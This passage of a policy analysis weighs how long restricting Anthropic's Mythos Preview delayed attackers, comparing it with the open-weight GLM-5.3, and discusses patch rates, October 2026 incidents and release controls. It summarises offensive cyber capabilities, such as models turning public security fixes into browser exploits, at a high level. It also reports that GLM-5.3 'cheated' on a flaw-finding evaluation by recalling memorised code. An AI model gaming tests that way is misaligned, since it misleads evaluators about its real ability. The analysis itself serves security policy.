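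Anthropic's researchers compared GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview in their own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reports the results in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

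If GLM-5.3 is the best substitute an attacker can get, the uplift denied by withholding Mythos Preview is

56/410 − 50/410 = 13.7% − 12.2% = 1.5 percentage points.

The difference is six exploits in 410 attempts, which could easily be due to chance. If every attempt were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from a lead of about 3 percentage points for GLM-5.3 to a lead of about 6 for Mythos Preview. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, because the models made repeated attempts at the same 41 flaws.

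Anthropic has a stake in this result because it supports the company's decision to restrict Mythos Preview and its criticism of a competitor's release. The comparison also leaves out Mythos 5, the newer model that Anthropic was restricting by September. Z.ai itself reports that GLM-5.3 is almost 24 points behind Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, so withholding Mythos 5 probably denied attackers much more capability than the comparison's 1.5-point gap suggests.

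GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could tie on this benchmark and still differ in how useful they are in a real attack, because Anthropic counted successful attempts rather than flaws exploited. At ten attempts per flaw, GLM-5.3 could have reached 50 successes by exploiting 5 flaws every time or 25 flaws twice each. The second result would be far more useful to an attacker, who needs an exploit for software that his victim runs. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview has exploited at least 21 of the 41 flaws across two versions of the test, and a fair comparison would need the same count for GLM-5.3.

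ExploitBench also leaves out part of an attacker's work. It gives the model a known flaw and the patch that fixes it, whereas a real attacker may have to find the flaw, get past the browser's other defences and then move through the victim's network. Finding flaws can take a lot of checking. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that CyberGym's search for new flaws produced 759 crashes, but checking them by hand confirmed only 9 zero-days.

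The security research company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, which require a model to choose a route, complete steps in order and recover from mistakes. GLM-5.3 finished 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra finished 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The difference is large, but the scores don't give an exact gap because the scenarios weren't identical.

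Irregular also found that a model may recognise an answer instead of working it out. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some of those runs, the remembered code only supported a finding the model had already made. Closed models also use remembered code, so this doesn't necessarily give GLM-5.3 an advantage over them. But it makes scores on public code a poor guide to how well any model will find flaws in a company's private software.

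Memory can't explain everything GLM-5.3 did. In one session with Anthropic's researchers, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the victim's computer. In another test, a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into an exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. These are single cases guided by experts, so they don't give a success rate, but they show that a skilled attacker can get serious results from the GLM-5.3 family. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later added to this evidence by using GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into exploits.

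Broader measurements disagree about where GLM-5.3 stands. In September, CAISI estimated that the model was around four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months in October. By CAISI's estimate, GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up by August with Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic first restricted, which it announced in April. By Epoch's estimate, GLM-5.3 had not yet caught up with Mythos Preview, because it was level with the best closed models of January or February, which were still about as good as Opus 4.6.

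### Why the estimates differ

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several hacking benchmarks combined | About 4 |
| CAISI, as reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking assessment | About 4 |
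| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different tasks, and the lag tends to be longer on tasks that require a model to work for a long time. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks and almost seven months behind on the network attack. Irregular's long scenarios suggest a similar lag for GLM-5.3, which made the kind of progress that closed models had begun to make eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

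Epoch AI's index combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploit writing, where open-weight models have usually been weakest. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend among closed models, a jump large enough to leave a wide gap in scores between one closed model and the next. If an open model scores in that gap, its measured lag depends on whether the evaluator compares it with the closed model above, the one below, or a line between them.

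The evaluators disagree on whether open models are closer to the frontier in hacking than in other work. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026, which is shorter than its estimate for hacking. A government that used the general figure to decide how long to restrict a hacking model could be wrong by months in either direction.

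The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research measured models by the length of the tasks they could complete, based on how long a human would need. On 291 tasks, open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. The length of task that the best models could complete had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could complete tasks about half as long as closed models could.

Lyptus then raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, and the model's limit rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the measured rate of progress, that increase equals log₂(10.5 / 3.1) × 5.7, or about ten months, which is longer than any lag in the table. An evaluator who gave a closed model the larger budget and an open model the smaller one could make the lag look far longer than it is.

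Giving both models a larger token budget may matter much less. When AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open models matched the same closed models as before. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A developer knows its own model well and may have tuned it to a particular harness, while an outside evaluator usually runs every model in the same simple harness. Attackers who work on a single open model for months could get more from it than the evaluator did, which would shorten the lag.

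The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) dates the announcement of Mythos Preview to 7 April, but the public first got a model of that class on 9 June, with Fable 5. If GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview, its lag would be any of the following.

| Counting from | To GLM-5.3's announcement (14 August) | To the release of its weights (two weeks later) |
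|---|---|---|
| Announcement of Mythos Preview (7 April) | 4.2 months | 4.7 months |
| General release of Fable 5 (9 June) | 2.2 months | 2.6 months |

Defenders' head start over attackers ends with the release of the weights, because until then Z.ai could control who used the model. Its length depends on when each defender got access. Glasswing's first partners could begin work in April, while an organisation that had to wait for Fable 5 had about two months less.

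An attacker who has only a home graphics card may have to wait longer, until a smaller model catches up. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for such a card. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for home cards matched the best models within a year, although the estimate was for general ability rather than hacking. An attacker who can rent larger machines doesn't have to wait for a smaller model.

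### Where the catch-up comes from

Developers first train a base model on an enormous amount of text and code, which takes most of the computing power. They then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, which is called post-training. According to Z.ai's launch post for GLM-5.3, which noze quotes, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training. If so, Z.ai raised its models' success rate on Anthropic's internal exploit benchmark from zero to 4% in about two months without training a new base model.

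Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports, although it called the resulting skills "emergent", which suggests that nobody aimed for them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says Z.ai used AI agents to build the practice environments, which let it produce more of them. Hacking suits this kind of training because a program can check whether an exploit works on a test machine, so a developer can reward a model for thousands of attempts without a person reading each one.

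General progress in coding probably contributed as well. A model that can read a large program, write code, run it and correct its own errors already has much of what it needs to find a flaw and write an exploit. Developers have strong commercial reasons to improve those abilities, and can't easily sell a good coding model that is useless for hacking. Coding and hacking ability don't match exactly, though. CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking but significantly worse on a private software-engineering test that the models couldn't have seen in training. Z.ai improved coding and trained on hacking tasks at the same time, so readers can't tell from GLM-5.3's scores how much each contributed.

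Critics offer another explanation, that the Chinese developers copied closed models. In a technique called distillation, a developer sends a closed model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Graphistry, a security company that tested GLM-5.2, suggested that the model had learned from closed models this way. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) covers the charge, which remains unproven. Z.ai did not respond to it. The Decoder suggests distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. That would make sense if Moonshot had copied a closed model whose safeguards blocked requests for exploits, since the training data would then lack those answers.

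Copying is a less convincing explanation for GLM-5.3's exploit writing. Only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 had classifiers meant to stop both offensive requests and attempts to copy it. Z.ai could have learned general coding from ordinary answers, but it would have had trouble collecting many examples of the best exploits. Similar answers from two models would be weak evidence of copying, because developers train on much of the same public text, including some written by other models. Account records showing mass queries from a developer, or an admission by its staff, would be much stronger evidence.

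How long a restriction can last depends partly on why open-weight models catch up. If their developers rely on copying closed models, a provider that blocks mass queries also slows its rivals, and the lag should grow. If they rely on post-training, withholding a closed model does little to slow them. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can also further post-train public weights, so people outside the company that released an open model can improve its hacking ability.

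## What defenders gain from the delay

While attackers wait for an open-weight model to catch up, defenders with early access can look for flaws and repair them. Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing with giving defenders such a head start. But the head start protects a user only if the repair reaches their machine before an attacker gets a comparable model.

### From discovery to installation

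Suppose 400 cinemas run the booking software that accepts an order for minus two tickets, and a tester with a restricted model finds the flaw in April. She has to reproduce it before she tells the software's maintainers, because models report many flaws that don't exist. The maintainers then write a patch, check that ordinary bookings still work and release a new version, which each cinema has to install. If a free model that can find the flaw comes out in September, a cinema that updated in June is already protected against that flaw. A cinema that leaves the update until October has gained nothing from the tester's work, and may be worse off, because attackers can use the published patch to find the flaw.

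Writing a patch and installing it both take time. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Claude Mythos Preview. By convention, finders keep a flaw's details private for 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes out before then, for about 45 days after its release, so that users have time to update. If maintainers need the full 90 days, users have no patch to install for three months.

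### A simple model of the head start

Let *V* be the number of flaws that defenders need to close, *r* the number of fixes that users install each month, and *L* the delay in months before attackers get a comparable model. Defenders install *rL* fixes in that time, and they can't close more flaws than there are, so

share closed before attackers catch up = the smaller of 1 and *rL*/*V*.

As an illustration, take 10,000 flaws and a delay of five months, which is within the four to seven months that AISI measured.

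| Fixes installed per month (illustration) | Share closed after five months | Gain from a sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 2 points |
| 1,000 | 50% | 10 points |
| 2,000 | 100% | None |

The same delay is worth five times as much to defenders who install 1,000 fixes a month as to those who install 200. Defenders can increase *r*, the rate at which they install fixes, whereas the length of the delay, *L*, depends largely on the developers of open-weight models.

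The slowest step limits *r*. If defenders can find 5,000 flaws a month and verify 1,500 but only patch and install 400, then *r* is 400 and they close 20% of the flaws in five months. A model that finds twice as many would leave the share at 20%. The formula also assumes that users start installing fixes on the first day. If the first fixes take two months to arrive, users have three months of installing fixes instead of five, and at 1,000 fixes a month the share falls from 50% to 30%.

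The model treats *V* as fixed, although developers keep adding flaws as they write new code. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) points out that patches, including those AI writes, can add flaws too. The model also counts every flaw equally, so defenders who closed 9,000 trivial flaws and left 1,000 serious ones in hospital software would score 90%. It covers only flaws that somebody has already found, and attackers may find others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he no longer expects defenders to be able to patch all the bugs, and gave hardware flaws as an example of what AI might find.

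### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. Most partners had found hundreds each in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

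It gave more detail about a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows how few of the serious flaws in those projects had passed each step by late May.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
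| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Anthropic explained that the 90 days had not yet run out and that it was probably missing some patches released without a public notice. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it without releasing details.

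The numbers had hardly improved by autumn. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, tracks the ledger in which Anthropic records its open-source findings of every severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes on 8 September. By 2 November, according to his next count in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had recorded 37,966 findings, published 7,349 of them and listed 217 as fixed. Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the eight weeks between the two counts.

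*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the 217 fixes as the project's whole result. That can't be right, because the ledger covers only Anthropic's open-source scan, and Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws by May. Even for open-source software, 217 is probably too low. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 CVEs (catalogued public flaws) to Anthropic's work, and Anthropic updates the ledger occasionally, in large batches. The count of 15 fixes in eight weeks may therefore reflect Anthropic's record-keeping as much as the maintainers' pace.

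Anthropic had also marked more than 1,650 findings as duplicates by November, up from 2 in September. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. Users are no worse off if another researcher gets a flaw fixed. But if honest researchers keep finding the same flaws independently, attackers, who won't report them, can find them too.

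In October, Anthropic published a much larger figure, claiming that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July and that its own open-source scanning had verified another 5,500. More than 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical. The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large. But these are still counts of flaws found, which raise *V* in the simple model. Closing 33,000 flaws in five months would take 6,600 installed fixes a month.

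Neither Anthropic's ledger nor VulnCheck's tally records how many users have installed the fixes, which is the figure needed for the model. The closest public substitute is how fast large vendors release fixes. Microsoft, a Glasswing partner, released around 100 security fixes a month in 2025 and more than 5,100 in total in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). But about 3,500 of those came in the September, October and November releases, after Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3 is the model that ended the head start, around two-thirds of Microsoft's 2026 fixes in that count came after it ended, and administrators still had to test and install them.

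The speed of repair also depends on who owns the code. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks with a publicly available model. Anthropic says they patched faster than open-source projects mainly because they were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that efforts to secure open-source software by finding flaws will probably fail if they ignore whether projects can respond. In October Anthropic launched a scanning service for open-source projects that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received and confirmed six, all of low severity. They had not yet assessed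 the other nine.

### When a repair helps the attacker

Open-source developers write their fixes in public, where attackers can compare the code before and after each change. Turning a fix into an exploit used to take an expert a long time. In June, the Atlantic Council reported that Mythos Preview had done it for recent flaws in Firefox and Windows within hours, at about $2,000 per exploit. Few attackers had access to a model that could do this at the time.

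In October, Epoch AI showed that an open-weight model could do the same kind of work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes giving GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. For each of six successive Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened it. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each release and once needed only 12. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and no provider's safeguards interrupted the work.

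The $1,000 excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, or over $16,000 per release. An attacker would have to pay for some of that preparation once, but could then reuse it. Against the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 needed not only the public fixes but also a separate, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other defences. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after Epoch reported it, so similar attacks should now be harder.

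Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

These results complicate the case for a head start. Each of the thousands of fixes a programme produces can hint at the flaw it repairs, which exposes users who update late to anyone who can read the hint. Leaving the flaws unrepaired would be worse, since attackers can find flaws without hints. It would be better to shorten the patch gap by getting fixes to users sooner.

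A rough calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose developers publish fixes at an even rate, ship each in the next release, and users install it at once. If releases are *T* days apart and an attacker needs *x* days to build an exploit, with *x* no greater than *T*, a flaw is exposed for an average of

(*T* − *x*)² / 2*T* days.

If the attacker needs two days (*x* = 2), users are exposed to each flaw for an average of about 12 days when developers release every four weeks, and 1.8 days when they release weekly. Releasing every fix within two days would reduce the exposure to zero. If the attacker needs only 12 hours, as in GLM-5.3's fastest attempt, the average under weekly releases rises to 3 days. Users also take time to install releases, which adds to their exposure.

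Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which Ament and colleagues think may be too slow. They suggest that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, move them from test versions to the public release faster, and avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. But private fixes get less outside scrutiny, and a faster release leaves less time to catch a patch that breaks something. Keeping source code secret is becoming less useful because AI is getting better at reconstructing readable code from a finished program, as Mythos did with Windows.

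### "Black October"

By October, attackers had been able to download GLM-5.3 for more than a month. So many serious flaws and intrusions became public within days of each other that month that people in online forums called it "Black October". The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) cautions that a newly disclosed vulnerability does not necessarily mean an attack has taken place. Some of the news was also about earlier attacks, such as one in which attackers tampered with the update servers of AOMEI Backupper, a backup program, between April and July.

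The most serious disclosure concerned PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server language outsiders can identify. Two flaws in it could let an attacker take over a web server. Researchers had raised the possibility of such an attack in 2004 but could not make one work. Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that two security companies found the flaws with AI. Calif used OpenAI's models under OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative, and Wiz, which Google owns, used in-house models.

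The PHP Foundation announced on 20 October that a fix would come the next day. Details leaked before it was ready, and the foundation had to release it early. The fix didn't cover older versions of PHP, so volunteers wrote patches for those. Cloudflare's chief executive said that attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions afterwards. According to *The Hackening* (2026), a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz, Amazon reported that attackers had been exploiting the flaws since 17 October, four days before the planned disclosure. He also quotes Dan Lorenc, whose team had heard only a rumour that something was coming in PHP and found the same flaw that night by asking a leading model to look for serious vulnerabilities.

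The month's intrusions are harder to connect to particular models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* describes a criminal whose AI agents hacked into more than 100 companies, and an attacker who used an AI tool called ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) covers largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America.

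| Event in October 2026 | What is known about the AI involved |
|---|---|
| Two PHP flaws | Defenders found them with OpenAI's and Google's models; the attackers' tools are unknown |
| Attacks on 400 Latin American financial institutions | Models from Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Elon Musk's AI company |
| More than 100 companies hacked by one criminal's agents | The Center for AI Safety names no model |
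| ARTEX attacks on hundreds of organisations | The Center for AI Safety names no underlying model |
| Failure of refrigerators in French supermarkets after an attack | People suspected AI, but nobody has confirmed it |
| Guessable keys at eMudhra, a company that certifies websites | The company had generated the keys badly in April 2025 |

The Latin American attacks are the only ones in the table with any sign of an open-weight developer's model, and the attackers used that model, from Moonshot, together with models from two American companies. Nobody has shown that the attacks would have failed without it. The evidence may understate the role of open models, because their developers have no logs of how downloaded copies are used. But defenders using closed models made the best-documented discoveries of the month. If open models had stayed six months further behind, the PHP flaws would probably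 still have become known in October.

The disclosures did not slow in November. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities, and attackers were known to be exploiting only one of them. Attackers quickly began exploiting a new flaw in some installations of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, and CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it. At least one group installed a backdoor that appeared to have been written with AI. OpenSSH's developers said they would release fixes more often instead of saving them up, because other researchers had repeatedly rediscovered flaws that AI tools had already found.

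On 17 November, details of a flaw in Java leaked before the planned date, as had happened with PHP. Hackaday reports that Java's developers shipped fixes that afternoon, but organisations had to replace Java everywhere they used it, including inside packaged applications. The same week, a researcher found that an attacker had planted malicious code on the sites of 178 organisations through Optimizely, a service for testing web pages. Hackaday's account doesn't mention AI in that attack.

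The companies with the strongest models responded by giving defenders more help. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, reports that OpenAI offered a new model, ChatGPT Cyber, to its highest tier of vetted users and announced a $1 billion initiative for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had used the model to find 948 potential problems in Linux's core code and to prepare patches. Good patches could relieve the bottleneck, but maintainers still have to check them. Fernholz writes that many defenders feel the AI companies have given them more work than they can handle.

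Most of the flaws disclosed in 2026 seem not to have led to attacks. About 95,000 CVEs had appeared by mid-November, while CISA had added only around 200 entries to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, attackers had exploited two. These are minimum counts, because exploitation often takes time to discover, but they seem too low for every criminal to have gained a powerful new hacking tool.

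### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, had predicted something like this shortly before Black October. He took GLM-5.3 to be as capable as Mythos Preview, which commentators had treated as a weapon that could destabilise society in the wrong hands. More than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence of change. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends.

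In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits the forecasts he was answering. In April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", with attackers holding unknown exploits for essentially all software. Anthropic had written more cautiously that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert considers Mowshowitz's forecast the most reasonable of the three, and thinks the chaos has so far been limited to companies that run large digital products.

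By 30 October Lambert largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and stressed that he isn't a security expert. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and he gave more credit to people who had calmly predicted a period of instability. He thought Epoch's Firefox attack supported part of his case, because an attacker with a working exploit still has to take several more steps, such as getting victims to visit the page.

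The timing of the releases weakens Lambert's comparison. GLM-5.3's weights came out almost five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and defenders had used that time to fix some of the vulnerabilities Mythos could find. If Anthropic had released Mythos's weights in April, attackers could have used it on software without those fixes. The calm after GLM-5.3's release can therefore show what would have happened in April only if the fixes made little difference. VulnCheck's low count of open-source fixes supports Lambert, since so few fixes can't explain the calm, but the large numbers of fixes at Mozilla and Microsoft count against him.

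Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, called the debate over restricting Mythos moot as early as June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Uren took the agencies to believe that nobody could keep these capabilities from malicious users any longer. The quoted warning describes only the threat, so that conclusion may be more Uren's than the agencies'.

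Uren's main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave vague instructions and hid his identity so badly that researchers found his CV on the server he was attacking from. The models did much of the technical work, and their safeguards rarely hindered him. Uren argues that by June the hacker could have done as well with an open-weight model on his own machine. He concludes that governments should prepare for everyone to have a Mythos-level model on their own computer, and focus on securing systems.

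Uren's case is strong for ordinary break-ins, which never needed a model like Mythos. It was weaker for exploits against well-defended software, and he conceded that the open model he discussed had trailed closed ones at finding and exploiting flaws. Around the same time, Semgrep co-founder Drew Dennison said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that "nothing open-weight" was close to Mythos at writing exploits. GLM-5.3 changed that by the end of August. Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months, so Uren was closer on timing. But even in June, restricting Mythos would stay useful for about two more months. Following his advice to secure systems is also what makes a delay useful, because users then install more fixes while it lasts.

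### How to tell a useful delay from an overstated danger

If the worst forecasts keep proving wrong, supporters of Glasswing can say that the delay gave defenders time to fix the dangerous flaws, while critics can say that the flaws were never as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. Few disasters would fit both explanations, so counting disasters won't show which is right. In a hypothetical example, Mythos Preview finds 1,000 flaws in April, and somebody later runs GLM-5.3 on the same software.

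| Invented example | The delay worked | The danger was overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws GLM-5.3 can exploit in the April versions | 300 | 300 |
| Of those, still open on most machines in late August | 30 | 280 |
| Of those, exploited by attackers by December | 2 | 2 |

The number of exploited flaws is the same under both explanations, so the middle row helps distinguish them. If users had closed most of the exploitable flaws before the weights came out, the delay protected them. If most were still open and attackers left them alone, something else protected users. The flaws may have been too awkward to use, or criminals may have had easier ways in. If the top row showed 5 instead of 300, that would suggest GLM-5.3 was a poorer substitute for Mythos than its test scores implied, in which case the calm after its release would show little about either explanation.

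Anthropic and its partners could supply much of this evidence. They know which flaws Mythos found in April, and vendors whose software reports its version number can estimate how many users had installed each fix by the end of August. Researchers could also compare software that Glasswing covered with similar software it did not cover. If attackers exploited the uncovered software much more often after August, that would be evidence that the delay helped. The comparison would have to account for the fact that Glasswing's members were already better defended than most and that their software is a more attractive target.

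Better information about attackers would also help. Investigators learned which models the hacker in Addis Ababa had used because they obtained his working files. Similar files from later intrusions would show whether criminals have taken up GLM-5.3 and what they can do with it. Until then, a month or two without known attacks after a release is weak evidence of safety, because criminals need time to build a new model into their methods and victims need time to notice an intrusion. In the PHP case, attackers were at work for several days before the public learned of the flaw.

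## Restricting the release of model weights

Z.ai could have kept GLM-5.3 from attackers by leaving the weights on its own servers. Once it published them in late August 2026, nobody could recall the copies. The developer of an open-weight model can therefore limit who uses it only before releasing the weights.

The developer has only weak options after releasing the weights. It can forbid misuse in the licence, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited this. AISI suggests replacing a withdrawn model with a safer one, and marking weights so that investigators can trace a copy. But an attacker has no reason to switch to the safer model, and can remove the marks with some effort.

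### Testing and filtering before release

AISI's safeguards researchers rated the measures available for open-weight models, and described the ratings as their best guesses. They considered full-access audits and curating the training data especially important. Audits show how dangerous a release would be, and curating the data makes the model less dangerous.

In a full-access audit, the auditors get the weights as well as the model's answers, so they can alter the model as an attacker would. Suppose a model completes 5 of 100 exploit-writing tasks and refuses most of the rest, but completes 35 after the auditors train it further on exploit writing. The first score measures what an ordinary user would get from the model. The second is closer to what a skilled attacker could get from the downloaded weights, though it is still only a lower bound.

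Curating the training data means removing harmful material before the model learns from it. AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models, found that this could be more than ten times as effective as defences added afterwards at resisting malicious retraining, without significantly reducing performance.

But that experiment removed text about biological threats, and knowledge of hacking is harder to remove. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is in a specialised literature that most users never need, whereas a hacker mostly uses the skills of a good programmer. To write code that stops a cinema's customers from ordering minus two tickets, for example, a model has to understand what the program would do without it. A developer could filter out published exploits and guides to attacking networks, but a model that codes well could work out some of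 what they contained. Filtering more broadly would also remove bug reports and security fixes, which teach a model to write safe software.

Z.ai's experience shows how closely these skills are connected. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 in training for exploiting flaws as well as finding them, and the model's exploit score more than doubled, which Z.ai had not intended. A developer can leave such exercises out of training, which costs less than filtering all its data, but someone else can train the model on them once the weights are public.

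Chinese developers have nevertheless begun to reduce their models' hacking capabilities. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent had done so with its Hy4 model before releasing it and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They describe recent Chinese models as weaker at attack and better at defence. An ordinary benchmark can confirm this, but testing whether the reduction survives further training requires a full-access audit.

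### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would spend the next two weeks testing the model and strengthening its safety controls before publishing the weights. Axios reported that until then, only selected security partners would get access, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as available through Z.ai's subscriptions and paid developer service. If so, Z.ai delayed downloads of the weights, but paying customers could already use the model on servers that Z.ai controlled.

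Neither account names the partners. Z.ai published the model's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench, but it doesn't seem to have said what result would have made it withhold the weights. It had also set the length of the delay while the tests were still unfinished. This suggests the tests were meant to prepare for a release Z.ai had already decided on.

Z.ai's preparation included warning the owners of vulnerable software. It opened a disclosure site on the day of the announcement and claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. Some were in Linux and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Ding and Anderson confirm that Z.ai carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to flaws before it published the weights.

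Repairs of this kind still protect users after release, unlike the model's own safeguards. But two weeks is very little time to make them. If users installed 1,000 fixes a month, they would close about 470 of the 2,400 flaws in two weeks, or roughly a fifth. Maintainers had taken two weeks on average just to write patches for the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found, so a maintainer who first heard from Z.ai on 14 August might have finished the patch only as the weights came out. Z.ai may have reported many of the flaws earlier, which would have given users more time.

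*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, while those of the full model were still to come. Anthropic's researchers later got Flash to combine two known flaws into an exploit, so delaying only the largest model in a family may leave attackers with much of what they need.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the launch by warning that open-weight models with nearly the best hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, but Z.ai itself acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

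### Making openness depend on the evidence

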